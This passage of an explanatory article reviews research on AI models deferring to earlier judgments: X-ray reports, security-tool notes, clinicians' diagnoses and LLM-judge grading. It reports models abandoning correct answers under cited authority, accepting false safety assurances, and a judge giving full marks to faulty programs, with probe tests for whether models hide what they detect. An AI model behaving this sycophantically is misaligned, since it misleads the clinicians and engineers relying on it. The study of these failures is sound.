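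Shapira and colleagues could not run this test on the leading models, whose weights are not public, so the shared cause may not extend to Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Removing the weights also did not consistently reduce other behaviours that people call sycophancy, such as praising a user's poem too warmly.

The result also doesn't show that a model must lose useful updating when it becomes less sycophantic. The researchers left updating on corrections from reliable sources out of the behaviours they protected, to see what would happen to it. Protecting this behaviour might have preserved more of it, and training might separate it further from sycophancy.

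## When the model can check the judgment against an image or code

A model that has only the words "no fluid around the lungs" from a radiologist's report must estimate how reliable radiologists are. If the input also includes the X-ray, the model can look for the fluid. Similarly, if an analysis tool reports that line 12 of a program contains a safety check, the model can read line 12. The model can rely less on the source's track record only if it is able to interpret the evidence and does check it.

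### X-rays with the wrong report

*Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which take both images and text, notice when a report does not match an X-ray. The researchers paired 257 normal chest X-rays with abnormal reports and 481 abnormal X-rays with normal reports. Another 234 pairs combined an abnormal X-ray with the most similar normal report. For comparison, 738 X-rays kept their true reports. The models had to answer whether the visual evidence supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive.

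None of the four models answered "contradicts" for any mismatched pair. The table shows how often they answered "supports":

| Model | Normal X-ray, abnormal report | Abnormal X-ray, normal report | Abnormal X-ray, most similar normal report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 79.0% | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.4% | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.4% | 38.5% | 39.3% |

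The LLaVA models' figures are lower because all their other answers failed to follow the required format, not because they noticed more mismatches. InternVL2 answered "inconclusive" for 14.8% of the normal X-rays with abnormal reports, but for less than 3% of the abnormal X-rays with normal reports. All four models are small and fairly old.

### Does the model know that the report is wrong?

A model might detect that a judgment doesn't match the image or code and not say so, or it might fail to detect the mismatch. Urging the model to be frank helps only in the first case. Eldagla and colleagues argue that these models are uncertain and are not concealing anything.

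A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could partly separate matched pairs from mismatched ones, which seems to favour concealment. Its AUC was 0.64 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. To look for a hidden answer in InternVL2, they calculated how its internal activity differed between mismatched and matched pairs, then added that difference back at increasing strengths while the model was answering. If the model had been suppressing the answer "contradicts", this should have brought it out, but the model never gave that answer. "Supports" fell from 89.8% to 83.1%, and "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%.

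Removing the "inconclusive" option didn't help much either. InternVL2 then answered "contradicts" for 3.0% of the normal X-rays with abnormal reports and none of the abnormal X-rays with normal reports. It also answered "contradicts" for 1.3% of the correctly matched pairs. Its attention to the image was slightly lower when the report did not match, which Eldagla and colleagues interpret as the model relying on the text instead.

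These results are evidence against the idea that the model has a correct answer internally that it doesn't give, but the evidence that it detects the conflict between X-ray and report at all is weak. The matched pairs appear to be the same X-rays with their true reports. If so, normal reports made up 65% of the mismatched pairs used for the probe and 35% of the matched ones. A probe that detected only whether the report was normal would then reach an AUC of 0.65 without using the image. Eldagla and colleagues list two checks as future work: a text-only test of the probe and a test of whether the models can read these X-rays.

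### Why the written report dominates

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, measured how well models read the image and the text separately. The models had to classify 1,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. In the conflict condition, each X-ray came with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis:

| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen-2 VL |
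|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray and its own text | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% | 50% |
| X-ray with text from an opposite case | 18% | 17% | 20% |

In the conflict condition, the text always pointed to the wrong answer, so a model that ignored the X-ray and read the text correctly 83% of the time would score 17%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost exactly 17%. When the researchers swapped the X-ray instead and kept the text, GPT-5's accuracy fell by only one point.

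This behavior is close to what the rule for switching answers recommends, even though it looks like extreme over-deference. If a model is right 67% of the time from the image and 83% of the time from the text, it should usually follow the text when they disagree. If the errors are independent, the answer from the image then has only a 0.29 probability of being correct. A model that reads images poorly therefore has good reason to trust a report, even though doing so always fails in the conflict condition.

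The models can still be faulted for getting nothing from the image. Some X-rays are easy, and a model that read those with 95% confidence, and was right that often, should have overruled the text on them. It would then have been more accurate with both sources than with the text alone, but GPT-5's accuracy was 83% in both cases.

Restrepo and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible, because it includes far more text than paired images and text. Stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant text, though. When the researchers added up to five old reports about unrelated matters, such as a knee X-ray, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 79% to 66%. But GPT-5 could not ignore a wrong report about the body part in the image. Models newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may read X-rays better, and if they do, they should give the image more weight.

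### Systems that answer without the image

A high score on X-ray questions doesn't prove that a model used the X-rays. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, then asked the same questions with changed images. One text-only model was right 55.3% of the time, better than two of the five systems that received both the image and the question. On a set of questions where the finding was always present, the text-only model scored 91.8% because it usually answered "yes".

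The researchers tested which systems used the image by replacing each X-ray with one from another patient, for whom the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite answer and 14% when it had the same one, so its changes had little to do with the finding. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B used the image, changing about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite answer and about a quarter when it had the same one.

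The audit also included a task similar to checking a colleague's report. The systems had to say whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray, and 576 of the 696 sentences contained an error. Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL were about 29 points more accurate than the text-only model. But because most of the sentences were wrong, a system could gain accuracy just by answering "no" more often. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the scores on correct and wrong sentences. On that measure, the two systems were less than one point ahead of the text-only model, which could easily be chance. With only 120 error-free sentences, the test could have missed a modest benefit from seeing the X-ray.

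The models' confidence didn't show which answers depended on the image. When the researchers blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, the three image-using models changed between 18% and 34% of their correct answers, but they had been only slightly less confident in those answers than in the ones they kept. A model that keeps its answer may still have used the image, since an X-ray often shows signs of a disease in more than one place. Two radiologists who took a similar test changed 38% and 13% of their correct answers. On a balanced set of 200 cases, these radiologists were right 86% and 82% of the time, and the best system was right 73% of the time.

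### Better grounding and more agreement

*To Agree or To Be Right?* (Aranya and Desai, 2026) reports that, among six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, those that relied more on the image were easier to talk out of correct answers. After each correct answer, a prompt cited a senior radiologist, a unanimous panel of five radiologists or a professional guideline in support of a wrong one. Qwen3-VL had the best score for grounding, meaning reliance on the image, but kept 0% of its correct answers in every condition. IDEFICS2 had a much worse grounding score and kept 22% to 37% of its correct answers on the main set of radiology questions.

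This trade-off is less certain than it sounds. Some of the correlation between the two scores may come from how they are calculated. The grounding score measures how uncertain a model's next-word predictions are when the researchers blur the image, so confident models score better. The sycophancy score weights each abandoned answer by the model's original confidence in it, so confident models score worse. Qwen3-VL abandoned every answer, so its sycophancy score of 0.91 is its average confidence. LLaVA-1.5 is also a clear exception to the trade-off, with the worst grounding score and a retention rate below 2%. The correlation across the six models could also be due to chance.

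Switching to the panel's answer may also be justified, since five independent opinions can outweigh even a confident answer. The guideline is a worse reason to switch. It was written without seeing the image, so it can describe what a disease usually looks like but can't establish what this patient's image shows. Yet on all three sets of questions, MedGemma changed every correct answer that the guideline contradicted.

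One of those sets contained pathology images, and the results were similar. When a single expert contradicted them, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma kept 0% of their correct answers, IDEFICS2 kept 19.5% and LLaVA-Med kept 37.0%. When the panel contradicted it, LLaVA-Med kept 3.0%. The published prompts mention only radiologists, whose opinions about tissue under a microscope deserve less weight than a pathologist's.

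### Pathology slides

No study seems to have paired whole pathology slides with true and mismatched reports, as Eldagla and colleagues did with X-rays. Several studies have tested whether models use the slide at all. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models about cancer spread on 129 lymph-node slides. Each model was shown a blank image, the whole slide, and just the area a person had marked as cancerous. Most models gave the same answers all three times.

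A model can learn from its training questions to answer without using the image. According to *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a pathology model called SlideChat answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it, and showing it the wrong slide made no measurable difference. The language model SlideChat was built on scored only 43.5% without the slide, so SlideChat had evidently learned which answers tend to be correct for which questions. If such a model agrees with a pathologist, its agreement is almost no evidence that the pathologist is right, even though the slide was in its input.

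Models can do better when they can look closely. A pathology slide may contain billions of pixels, too many to take in at once. In *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025), GPT-5 could move around the slide and zoom in. It answered 57.0% of a set of expert questions correctly, compared with 45.3% from the text alone. A pathologist who reviewed 28 of its reasoning traces found that it sometimes settled on an early hypothesis and reinterpreted contrary findings to fit. A model that examines the slide may therefore still check it selectively, and a diagnosis in the referral note could supply that early hypothesis.

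### True and false notes about code

Language models are much better at reading code than X-rays, so code is a cleaner test of whether they check a claim when they can. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions and asked whether each contained a security flaw. The functions came in 916 pairs, each with a flawed function and the programmers' fixed version. They tested 11 model configurations in 16,572 audits.

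The earlier judgments in this study came from a program that Liu and Gao wrote, not from a person. The program lists risky operations, such as reading from an array, and notes which safety checks protect each one and which seem to be missing. Liu and Gao then made false versions of these notes. A false assurance stated that a flawed function contained the missing check, and cited a line. For example, it might say that line 12 checked a number when line 12 only returned an error code. A false alarm stated that a fixed function lacked a check that it did contain. The model could refute either kind by reading the function.

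True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points in the two configurations that received all of them, which could be chance. This is unsurprising, because the notes described code that the model already had. False notes had very different effects depending on their direction. The table compares them with true notes about the same operations, for the first four configurations. It also shows how often the model's answer disputed a false note:

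| Model | Flaws found, true notes → false assurances | Fixed functions cleared, true notes → false alarms | Disputed false assurances | Disputed false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% | 28% | 80% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% | 14% | 49% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% | 7% | 26% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% | 45% | 36% |

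In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced four models' detection of real flaws, by 13 to 19 points. The largest drops were in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations and sometimes raised it.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On a new sample, deepseek-chat lost only 6 points to false assurances, while qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected, lost 11. With all the samples combined, each model lost 8. A model's general tendency toward one verdict also limits how much a note can change its verdicts. Kimi K2.6 called nearly every function vulnerable, so neither kind of false note had much effect on it.

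### Why an alarm prompts a check and an assurance does not

An alarm about a missing check gives the model something to look for. Liu and Gao found that, in their written answers, models typically went to the operation, found the check and called the note a false positive. They were then more likely to clear the function than if a true note had merely listed the check. An assurance suggests that someone has already looked, and after one the models more often repeated the note as fact and moved on to other operations.

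False assurances might also be harder to refute, because the model has to establish that a check is absent instead of finding one that is present. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to compare each note with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could usually refute a false assurance when told to check, so it otherwise failed mainly because it didn't compare the note with the code. Difficulty still played some part. Among 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 of the fixed versions, but every false assurance in only 36 of the flawed ones.

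The prompt described the analysis as exact for the function's code, so a model that accepted this had little reason to recheck the notes. But the description applied to alarms as well as assurances, and most of the models disputed alarms much more often. The prompt also warned that the tool did not examine the rest of the program. A check missing from one function may exist in another that calls it, so even a true alarm is weaker evidence of a flaw than it appears. This could justify some of the scepticism about alarms, but not the acceptance of assurances that the code plainly contradicted.

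The models also rejected some correct warnings. In the same checking exercise, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the true concerns but only 2% of the true assurances. A model that checks alarms may therefore dismiss some real ones. Liu and Gao could not have detected this with their false alarms, which were all about fixed functions.

### Earlier verdicts and authorship

A scanner's output often includes a verdict with no specific claim to check. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, told eight models that an automated security analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". In a separate test, they attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Authorship may affect how likely the code is to contain a flaw, though it isn't a judgment about the code.

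For the C and C++ functions, the table shows how many percentage points more often a model flagged code after the alarming cue than after the reassuring one:

| Model | "VULNERABLE" instead of "SAFE": flawed code | The same: harmless code | Junior instead of senior author: flawed code | The same: harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +41 | +45 | +18 | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 | −1 | −2 |
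| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 | +20 | +17 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9 | −11 | −4 | −6 |

GPT 5.2 flagged less code, rather than more, after the tool's "VULNERABLE" verdict. Claude's figures for authorship are small because opposite changes nearly cancel out. It found 12 flaws only when the junior developer was the author and 15 others only when the senior engineer was.

Shahriar and colleagues emphasise that the cues made models more or less willing to flag code without making them better at telling flawed code from harmless code. That pattern doesn't by itself show that the models gave the cues too much weight. The researchers attached both verdicts to every function, so the verdicts contained no information about which functions had flaws. A perfect Bayesian who believed the tool would also have flagged more code of both kinds after "VULNERABLE".

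Their better evidence comes from the reasons the models gave. A model that responds to a warning by reading more carefully should find the actual flaw. In one comparison, GPT 5.2 correctly changed its verdict to "vulnerable" on nine functions, but it identified the real flaw in only two and was partly right about two more. In the other five, it described a problem that didn't exist. Tests that score only the final verdict would count all nine as successes.

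The cues most affected the detection of flaws that require careful reasoning, such as use of memory after the program has released it. The explicit verdicts shifted detection of these flaws by 20 points on average, compared with 13 for flaws with an obvious visual pattern. Some of this difference is reasonable, since the models are probably less sure about the flaws that require reasoning. But a scanner's mistaken "SAFE" also does the most damage on these flaws, because the model is least able to correct it there.

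These results seem to conflict with Liu and Gao's. A bare "VULNERABLE" made most models flag more harmless code, while Liu and Gao's false alarms about a particular operation did not, probably because they identified the code to check. A model can refute "this function never checks the array index" by finding the line that checks it, but to refute "VULNERABLE" it has to rule out every possible flaw. No experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of warning on the same functions and models.

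### Which judgments most need checking

Liu and Gao conclude that a tool's assurances need more checking than its alarms. Annotators estimated that the DeepSeek models' answers rejected 43% to 50% of the false assurances and 70% to 81% of the false alarms. An engineer who acts on a false alarm loses some time but will probably discover the mistake, whereas nobody has a reason to look again after accepting a false assurance.

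There are signs of the same problem with images. InternVL2 endorsed nearly all the normal reports attached to abnormal X-rays, and hedged more often when the report was abnormal and the X-ray normal. In the Dutch breast-screening programme, seeing a colleague's "normal" reading also seems to have discouraged human readers from recalling some women with cancer. But these four vision-language models never contradicted a report, whether it was normal or abnormal, so the evidence for an asymmetry is much weaker for images than for code.

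The two fields also call for different remedies. Models can usually read the evidence in code but need to be prompted to check it, which is why Liu and Gao had some success with a separate checking step. Asking a model to check an X-ray more carefully will achieve little if the model can barely tell a normal X-ray from an abnormal one. Until it reads images better, its agreement with the report should get very little weight.

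Converting an image into scores that a language model can read can help it check a report. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, used an image classifier to score each X-ray for nine possible findings, then gave the scores and a written report to a small language model. They combined two reports with two sets of scores so that each report was consistent with only one set. A model that used only the reports or only the scores could therefore be right just half the time. Before training, the language model stayed near 50% even with the scores. After training on 1,816 examples, it judged 98.5% of the pairs correctly. Because it compares the report with the scores and not with the X-ray itself, the trained model also inherits the classifier's mistakes.

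## When and how to show the model the earlier judgment

Whether a model should see an earlier judgment depends partly on who will use its answer. Suppose the model's own evidence gives answer A a probability of 0.80, and a clinician who is right 70% of the time says B. Combining that evidence with the clinician's opinion lowers the probability of A to 0.63, so A is still the better answer. But suppose the model reads the clinician's opinion first and reports 0.63, and the clinician takes this for an independent second opinion. The clinician then counts their own opinion a second time, which lowers the probability of A to 0.42 and changes the decision to B. No new evidence has been added, so A is still right in 63% of such cases and the change will usually be a mistake.

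Double counting also makes agreement look stronger than it is. If the clinician had said A, the probability of A should have risen to 0.90, but counting the clinician's opinion twice raises it to 0.96. The answer is A either way, but a clinician who orders another test whenever the chance of error is above 5% would order it at 0.90 and skip it at 0.96.

A person who plans to combine the model's estimate with their own opinion therefore needs an estimate made before the model was given that opinion. If the model makes the final decision, it should count the clinician's view once. A clinician could also avoid the double count by accepting 0.63 unadjusted as the combined result, but they would need to know that it already includes their view, and a model's answer often doesn't make this clear.

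### A trial of both orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to one of two ways of working with a customised version of GPT-4. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted a written case into the system and could read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, they answered first, then pasted in the case and their answer, and could revise that answer after reading the reply. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps.

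The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group scored 82%. Before seeing the AI's reply, the AI-second group averaged 75%, which is the trial's figure for physicians without AI. Some of that group's improvement may therefore come from taking a second look at the case. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

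The paper gives three figures for the AI alone: 90% in the abstract, an average of 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 87% is the one to compare with the other averages, and neither group of physicians did better. This is not very surprising, because the physicians and GPT-4 had the same written case, and no physician had examined a patient or heard anything the text left out.

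GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's input, but in the AI-second group that input was already in the message. Everett and colleagues checked 58 sampled analyses against the answers that physicians had written before seeing any AI output. When GPT-4 had the physician's answer, its supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had only the case. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

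That sample covered only two of the six cases, but a larger experiment had a similar result. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same six cases with and without 67 of the physicians' answers, 20 times each. GPT-4o shared at least three diagnoses with the physician in 8.3% of runs without the answer and 79.4% of runs with it.

Once the clinician and the AI had each given an opinion, the trial's system could produce a table combining the two. The table listed each candidate diagnosis, labelled its source as the clinician, the AI or both, and summarised the evidence for and against it. These labels could prevent double counting by showing physicians which ideas are new. But if GPT-4 copies a diagnosis from the physician, the label will be "both", which looks like independent agreement. In the AI-second group, 97% of physicians said seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in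 their own list, and some of that added confidence was probably unjustified. GPT-4 also omitted the table in 10% of that group's cases, although it had been instructed to include it.

Having the AI answer first protects its independence but not the physician's. Everett and colleagues suspect that an AI's suggestions are more persuasive when physicians read them before deciding for themselves. A hospital can avoid both problems by having the physician record an answer while the software sends only the case to the model. The software can then show each the other's answer. In the AI-second group, this would only have required leaving the physician's answer out of the first message.

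Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's list before showing it the earlier judgment if the model is easily swayed. If a reasoning model is harder to sway, they recommend treating it as a separate second opinion instead of debating with it. They also warn that a model can be swayed when it combines the two opinions, even if the earlier steps kept them carefully apart.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

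Forensic examiners have a similar problem. They have to look at both a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene and a suspect's print to compare them, but seeing the suspect's print can change what they see in the smudge. According to Itiel Dror's article *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory began to put more emphasis on working in a fixed order after it wrongly identified a man named Mayfield, partly because an official review had found circular reasoning in that case.

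*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene and writes down what it shows and how confident they are before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner should never see information that is irrelevant to the task, such as a confession, and should see relevant information as late as possible.

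An earlier version of the procedure let examiners change their first analysis as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They cite an FBI study in which one examiner who made a wrong identification had substantially revised the analysis after seeing the suspect's print. They suggest limits such as capping the number of changes or allowing examiners to add features but not delete them. They also suggest making the limit depend on the examiner's recorded confidence. An examiner could revise a tentative judgment fairly freely, while revising a confident one might require a blind review by a colleague or might not be allowed.

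Dror and Kukucka later expanded the method to cover the order in which experts see all relevant information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the actual evidence and then consider how biasing, objective and relevant each further item is. A detective, for example, should watch the camera footage before reading what eyewitnesses said.

A hospital could apply the same procedure to an AI assistant by using two separate calls. The first gives the model the findings but not the physician's conclusion, and the software saves the model's answer and confidence. The second adds the conclusion, any reasons the physician gave, and what the hospital knows about the physician's reliability. The model then gives a combined answer and explains any change. This procedure is easier to enforce with a model than with a person, who may overhear the conclusion. But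 real records contain many other judgments, such as "known migraine" or an order for a heart test, so the first answer will rarely be fully independent.

The limits on changes would need adjusting for a model. Requiring extra review when it revises a confident answer makes more sense than banning the revision. A model with 0.95 confidence should still switch if a source that is right 97% of the time disagrees, but the disagreement means that one of two usually reliable parties has made a mistake.

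Showing the model its own first answer in the second call can also anchor it to that answer. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer after opposing advice much less often when it could see its first answer. If the physician's reliability is known, the software can avoid this by calculating the combined probability itself from the two separate opinions.

### When the model's own answer is wrong

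Studies have measured what happens when LLM judges, which are language models that score the output of other systems, commit to their own answer first. The answer under review is an earlier judgment on the same question. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge that solved the problem before comparing answers accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the answer under review. Telling a judge to reason step by step with that answer visible was far less effective. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, reports a 71.9% rate of wrongly accepted answers under that method.

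These judges accept an answer only if it matches their own, so the answer under review doesn't affect which answer they treat as correct. This is a sensible precaution when another system has been optimised to get past the judge. It would be a poor way to review the diagnoses of a physician who is right 90% of the time, because the judge would reject a correct diagnosis whenever its own was wrong.

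Gozel shows how this can fail. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, and the best-scoring programs served as examples for the next round. The scores combined Opus's judgments with results on visible tests, and separate hidden tests measured whether the programs worked. One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. With an ordinary judging prompt, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another got high scores but failed the hidden tests. The judge cited the faulty line of one program as a reason for giving it full marks. When the judge had to write its own solution first, no faulty program got a high score in either run.

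On another task, interpreting written durations, the judge's own solution was wrong. The number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 with the ordinary prompt to 50 and 75 when the judge committed first. In one of these runs, the programs ended with the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's solution.

A cheap test could have predicted the trouble. Gozel asked each judge to solve every task three times and scored the solutions on the hidden tests, at a cost of 15 pence for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 never solved the durations task and solved the ranges task only once, so its success on ranges may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the ranges task every time, and faulty programs seldom fooled it even with the ordinary prompt. The experiment covered only four small tasks, and the programs for two of them were correct from the start. Still, a hospital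 could test a model on old cases in the same way before relying on its first opinion.

### What is lost if the model never sees the judgment

Permanently hiding an earlier judgment is safe only when a person will add it later or when it contains no useful information. If the model makes the final decision and never sees the verdict of a more reliable physician, it will make mistakes that the physician could have corrected. It may also lose findings, for example when the radiologist's word "stable" is its only information about an old scan.

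If a clinician will make the decision, less is lost by withholding their judgment from the model, because they already know it. But a model that never sees the judgment can't point out that the clinician overlooked a laboratory result, or ask what they noticed that isn't in the record. So it is usually better to show the model the judgment later than to leave it out.

It also helps to separate a judgment from the findings recorded with it. The measurement "6 mm, also 6 mm two years ago" can go into the first call to the model, and "looks benign" into the second. If a report contains only the word "stable", the two can't be separated, so the model's first opinion will either lack the information from the old scan or not be fully independent.

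Some earlier judgments should never reach the model. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues asked eight models to rate texts from 0 to 5 and sometimes included a low score that the text had supposedly received earlier. They had drawn that score at random, so it deserved no weight. Seven of the eight models still gave lower ratings when they saw the score together with a note that the text was a revision. The researchers conclude that leaving such information out is the most direct safeguard.

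### Telling the model that the clinician may be wrong

When the judgment has to be in the input, the simplest remedy is to change the wording around it. Lopez and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One version of the prompt added a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, another described the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to omissions and errors, and a third did both.

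With any of the three prompts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash no longer left out the correct diagnosis more often after seeing a misleading list. With the statement of uncertainty, Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the correct diagnosis in 73.0% of runs after a misleading list, slightly more than the 70.5% on its own. The models still benefited greatly from expert lists.

The prompts made the models less likely to repeat harmful next steps from the misleading lists, but they worked worst for the most dangerous ones. The table gives averages for the three models:

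| Worst likely harm | Repeated at least once in 20 runs, before → after | Repeated in most runs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% → 20.7% | 23.2% → 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% → 19.0% | 24.2% → 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% → 23.5% | 7.7% → 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% → 23.5% | 3.7% → 2.9% |

GPT-5 accounts for much of the remaining problem. It repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once with the original prompt and between 37.0% and 51.9% with the new prompts, so at least one new prompt increased the rate.

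Lopez and colleagues added the same statement of uncertainty to expert and misleading lists, so the models couldn't use it to tell them apart. The statement may have worked because a model can doubt a list and still use it as a reminder. A model that sees "pernicious anaemia" on a list it doubts can check the diagnosis against the findings and recognise that it fits. If the list omits that diagnosis, a model that doubts the list has more reason to look beyond it.

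A hospital that added the statement to every note would misinform the model about clinicians who are sure. Lopez and colleagues suggest asking clinicians to flag their own uncertainty, which would give the model real information about reliability. Lopez and colleagues tested the prompts only on lists, not in arguments, so it is unclear whether a model told to doubt the clinician would also reject more correct arguments. This is a risk because in experiments by Shapira and colleagues, warnings against agreeing with users also made models less responsive to experts and textbooks.

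Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a stronger warning, which told GPT-4.1 to disregard any earlier scores and other information about previous attempts. The warning helped in one task but not in another. When GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories, seeing a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label. But when it rated a text, seeing a low earlier score reduced its rating by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Asking it to analyse the text step by step increased the effect to 0.63 points. The rating test used only one text, so the result may not hold for others.

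It would also be a mistake for the model to obey the warning completely and disregard every earlier label, because it would lose some useful evidence. The program that first sorted the messages was right about half the time. With three categories and evenly spread errors, a label from it has a likelihood ratio of about 2.

### Voting over repeated runs

A model that repeats a harmful suggestion in one run may leave it out in the next. Lopez and colleagues therefore ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all 21 model variants, this reduced the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and ten variants no longer repeated any. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 33.3%.

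Voting also removed good advice. When the clinician's list came from an expert, an average of only 73.1% of its helpful steps remained after the vote. The Gemini models kept just over half of them. GPT-4o kept 95.8%, but mainly because it repeated nearly everything the clinician suggested, good or bad.

The drop from 32.1% to 5.3% overstates the benefit for a clinician who runs the model only once, because the higher figure covers all 20 runs. Voting filters out lapses the model makes occasionally but reinforces those it makes in most runs. A step with a 30% chance of appearing in each run has only about a 2% chance of appearing in more than half of 20 runs and so surviving the vote. If the chance per run is 60%, the chance of surviving is about 76%.

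The 20 runs also all come from one model that has read the same clinician's list, so they are not 20 independent opinions. A step may appear in every run only because the clinician suggested it. To find independent support for a step, the hospital should look at runs that did not include the list.

### Checking each claim separately

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting their tool's notes so that models would stop trusting false assurances about safety checks in the code. The most promising change to the prompt reworded each assurance as something to verify, so a note such as "the length is checked" became "to verify: the tool reports that the length is checked". On the functions used to compare the first few methods, this raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found from 64% to 82%. On new functions, the gain was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

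They then moved the checking into a separate call. Before the audit, the model compares each claim in the notes with the code, quotes the lines that decide the matter, and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The audit prompt then includes the confirmed notes, the unclear ones marked as unconfirmed, and a list of claims that the code contradicts. Liu and Gao developed this method on one set of functions and tested it once on another. The table shows how many flaws the models found in spite of false assurances:

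| Method and model | Original notes | Changed presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded notes, deepseek-chat, first set | 64% | 82% |
| Reworded notes, deepseek-chat, new functions | 38% | 45% |
| Separate check, deepseek-chat, new functions | 54% | 66% |
| Separate check, qwen-plus, new functions | 78% | 84% |

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat is unlikely to be due to chance, and the method did not make the model less accurate when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the 6-point gain could be due to chance, as could the 5-point drop in the share of flaws it found after the separate check when the notes were true. The method needs twice as many model calls, though the checking call is short.

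The audit worked better when it included the refuted claims. During development, listing them as contradicted by the code raised detection by 13 points, while deleting them raised it by 6. Just printing the cited line of code next to each note did not help, even when the line plainly contradicted the note.

Removing all assurances from the notes didn't help either. Detection stayed about the same when the removed assurances were false and fell by 10 points when they were true. One likely reason is that the false notes also left out the tool's true warnings about the same operations. The models may have missed some flaws because those warnings were missing, not because they trusted the false assurances.

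Liu and Gao also had deepseek-chat audit the function without notes, then reconsider with them. They instructed it to keep its first verdict unless a note it had confirmed in the code gave a reason to change it. This raised detection under false assurances by only 5 points, but it was the only method that made true notes measurably useful, raising overall accuracy by 5 points. Forming its own view first seems to have helped the model use good evidence more than it helped it resist bad evidence. In Gozel's experiment, committing first had a much stronger effect, probably because the judge there had to compare solutions and could not simply be persuaded.

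### Why prompts worked in one study and not in the other

The tasks differ in what a doubtful model has to do. Lopez and colleagues mainly counted whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on a list, so a model that doubts the clinician can add its own ideas without working out which of the clinician's are wrong. A code auditor has to give a single verdict, and doubting an assurance isn't enough to establish whether the check exists. The auditor has to read the relevant lines, which the separate call made it do.

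The prompts also gave the models different information. When a prompt states that the clinician is unsure, the model should assume the clinician's judgment is less reliable. Liu and Gao's reworded prompt instructed the model to verify the assurances, but it still described the tool as accurate, which worked against that instruction.

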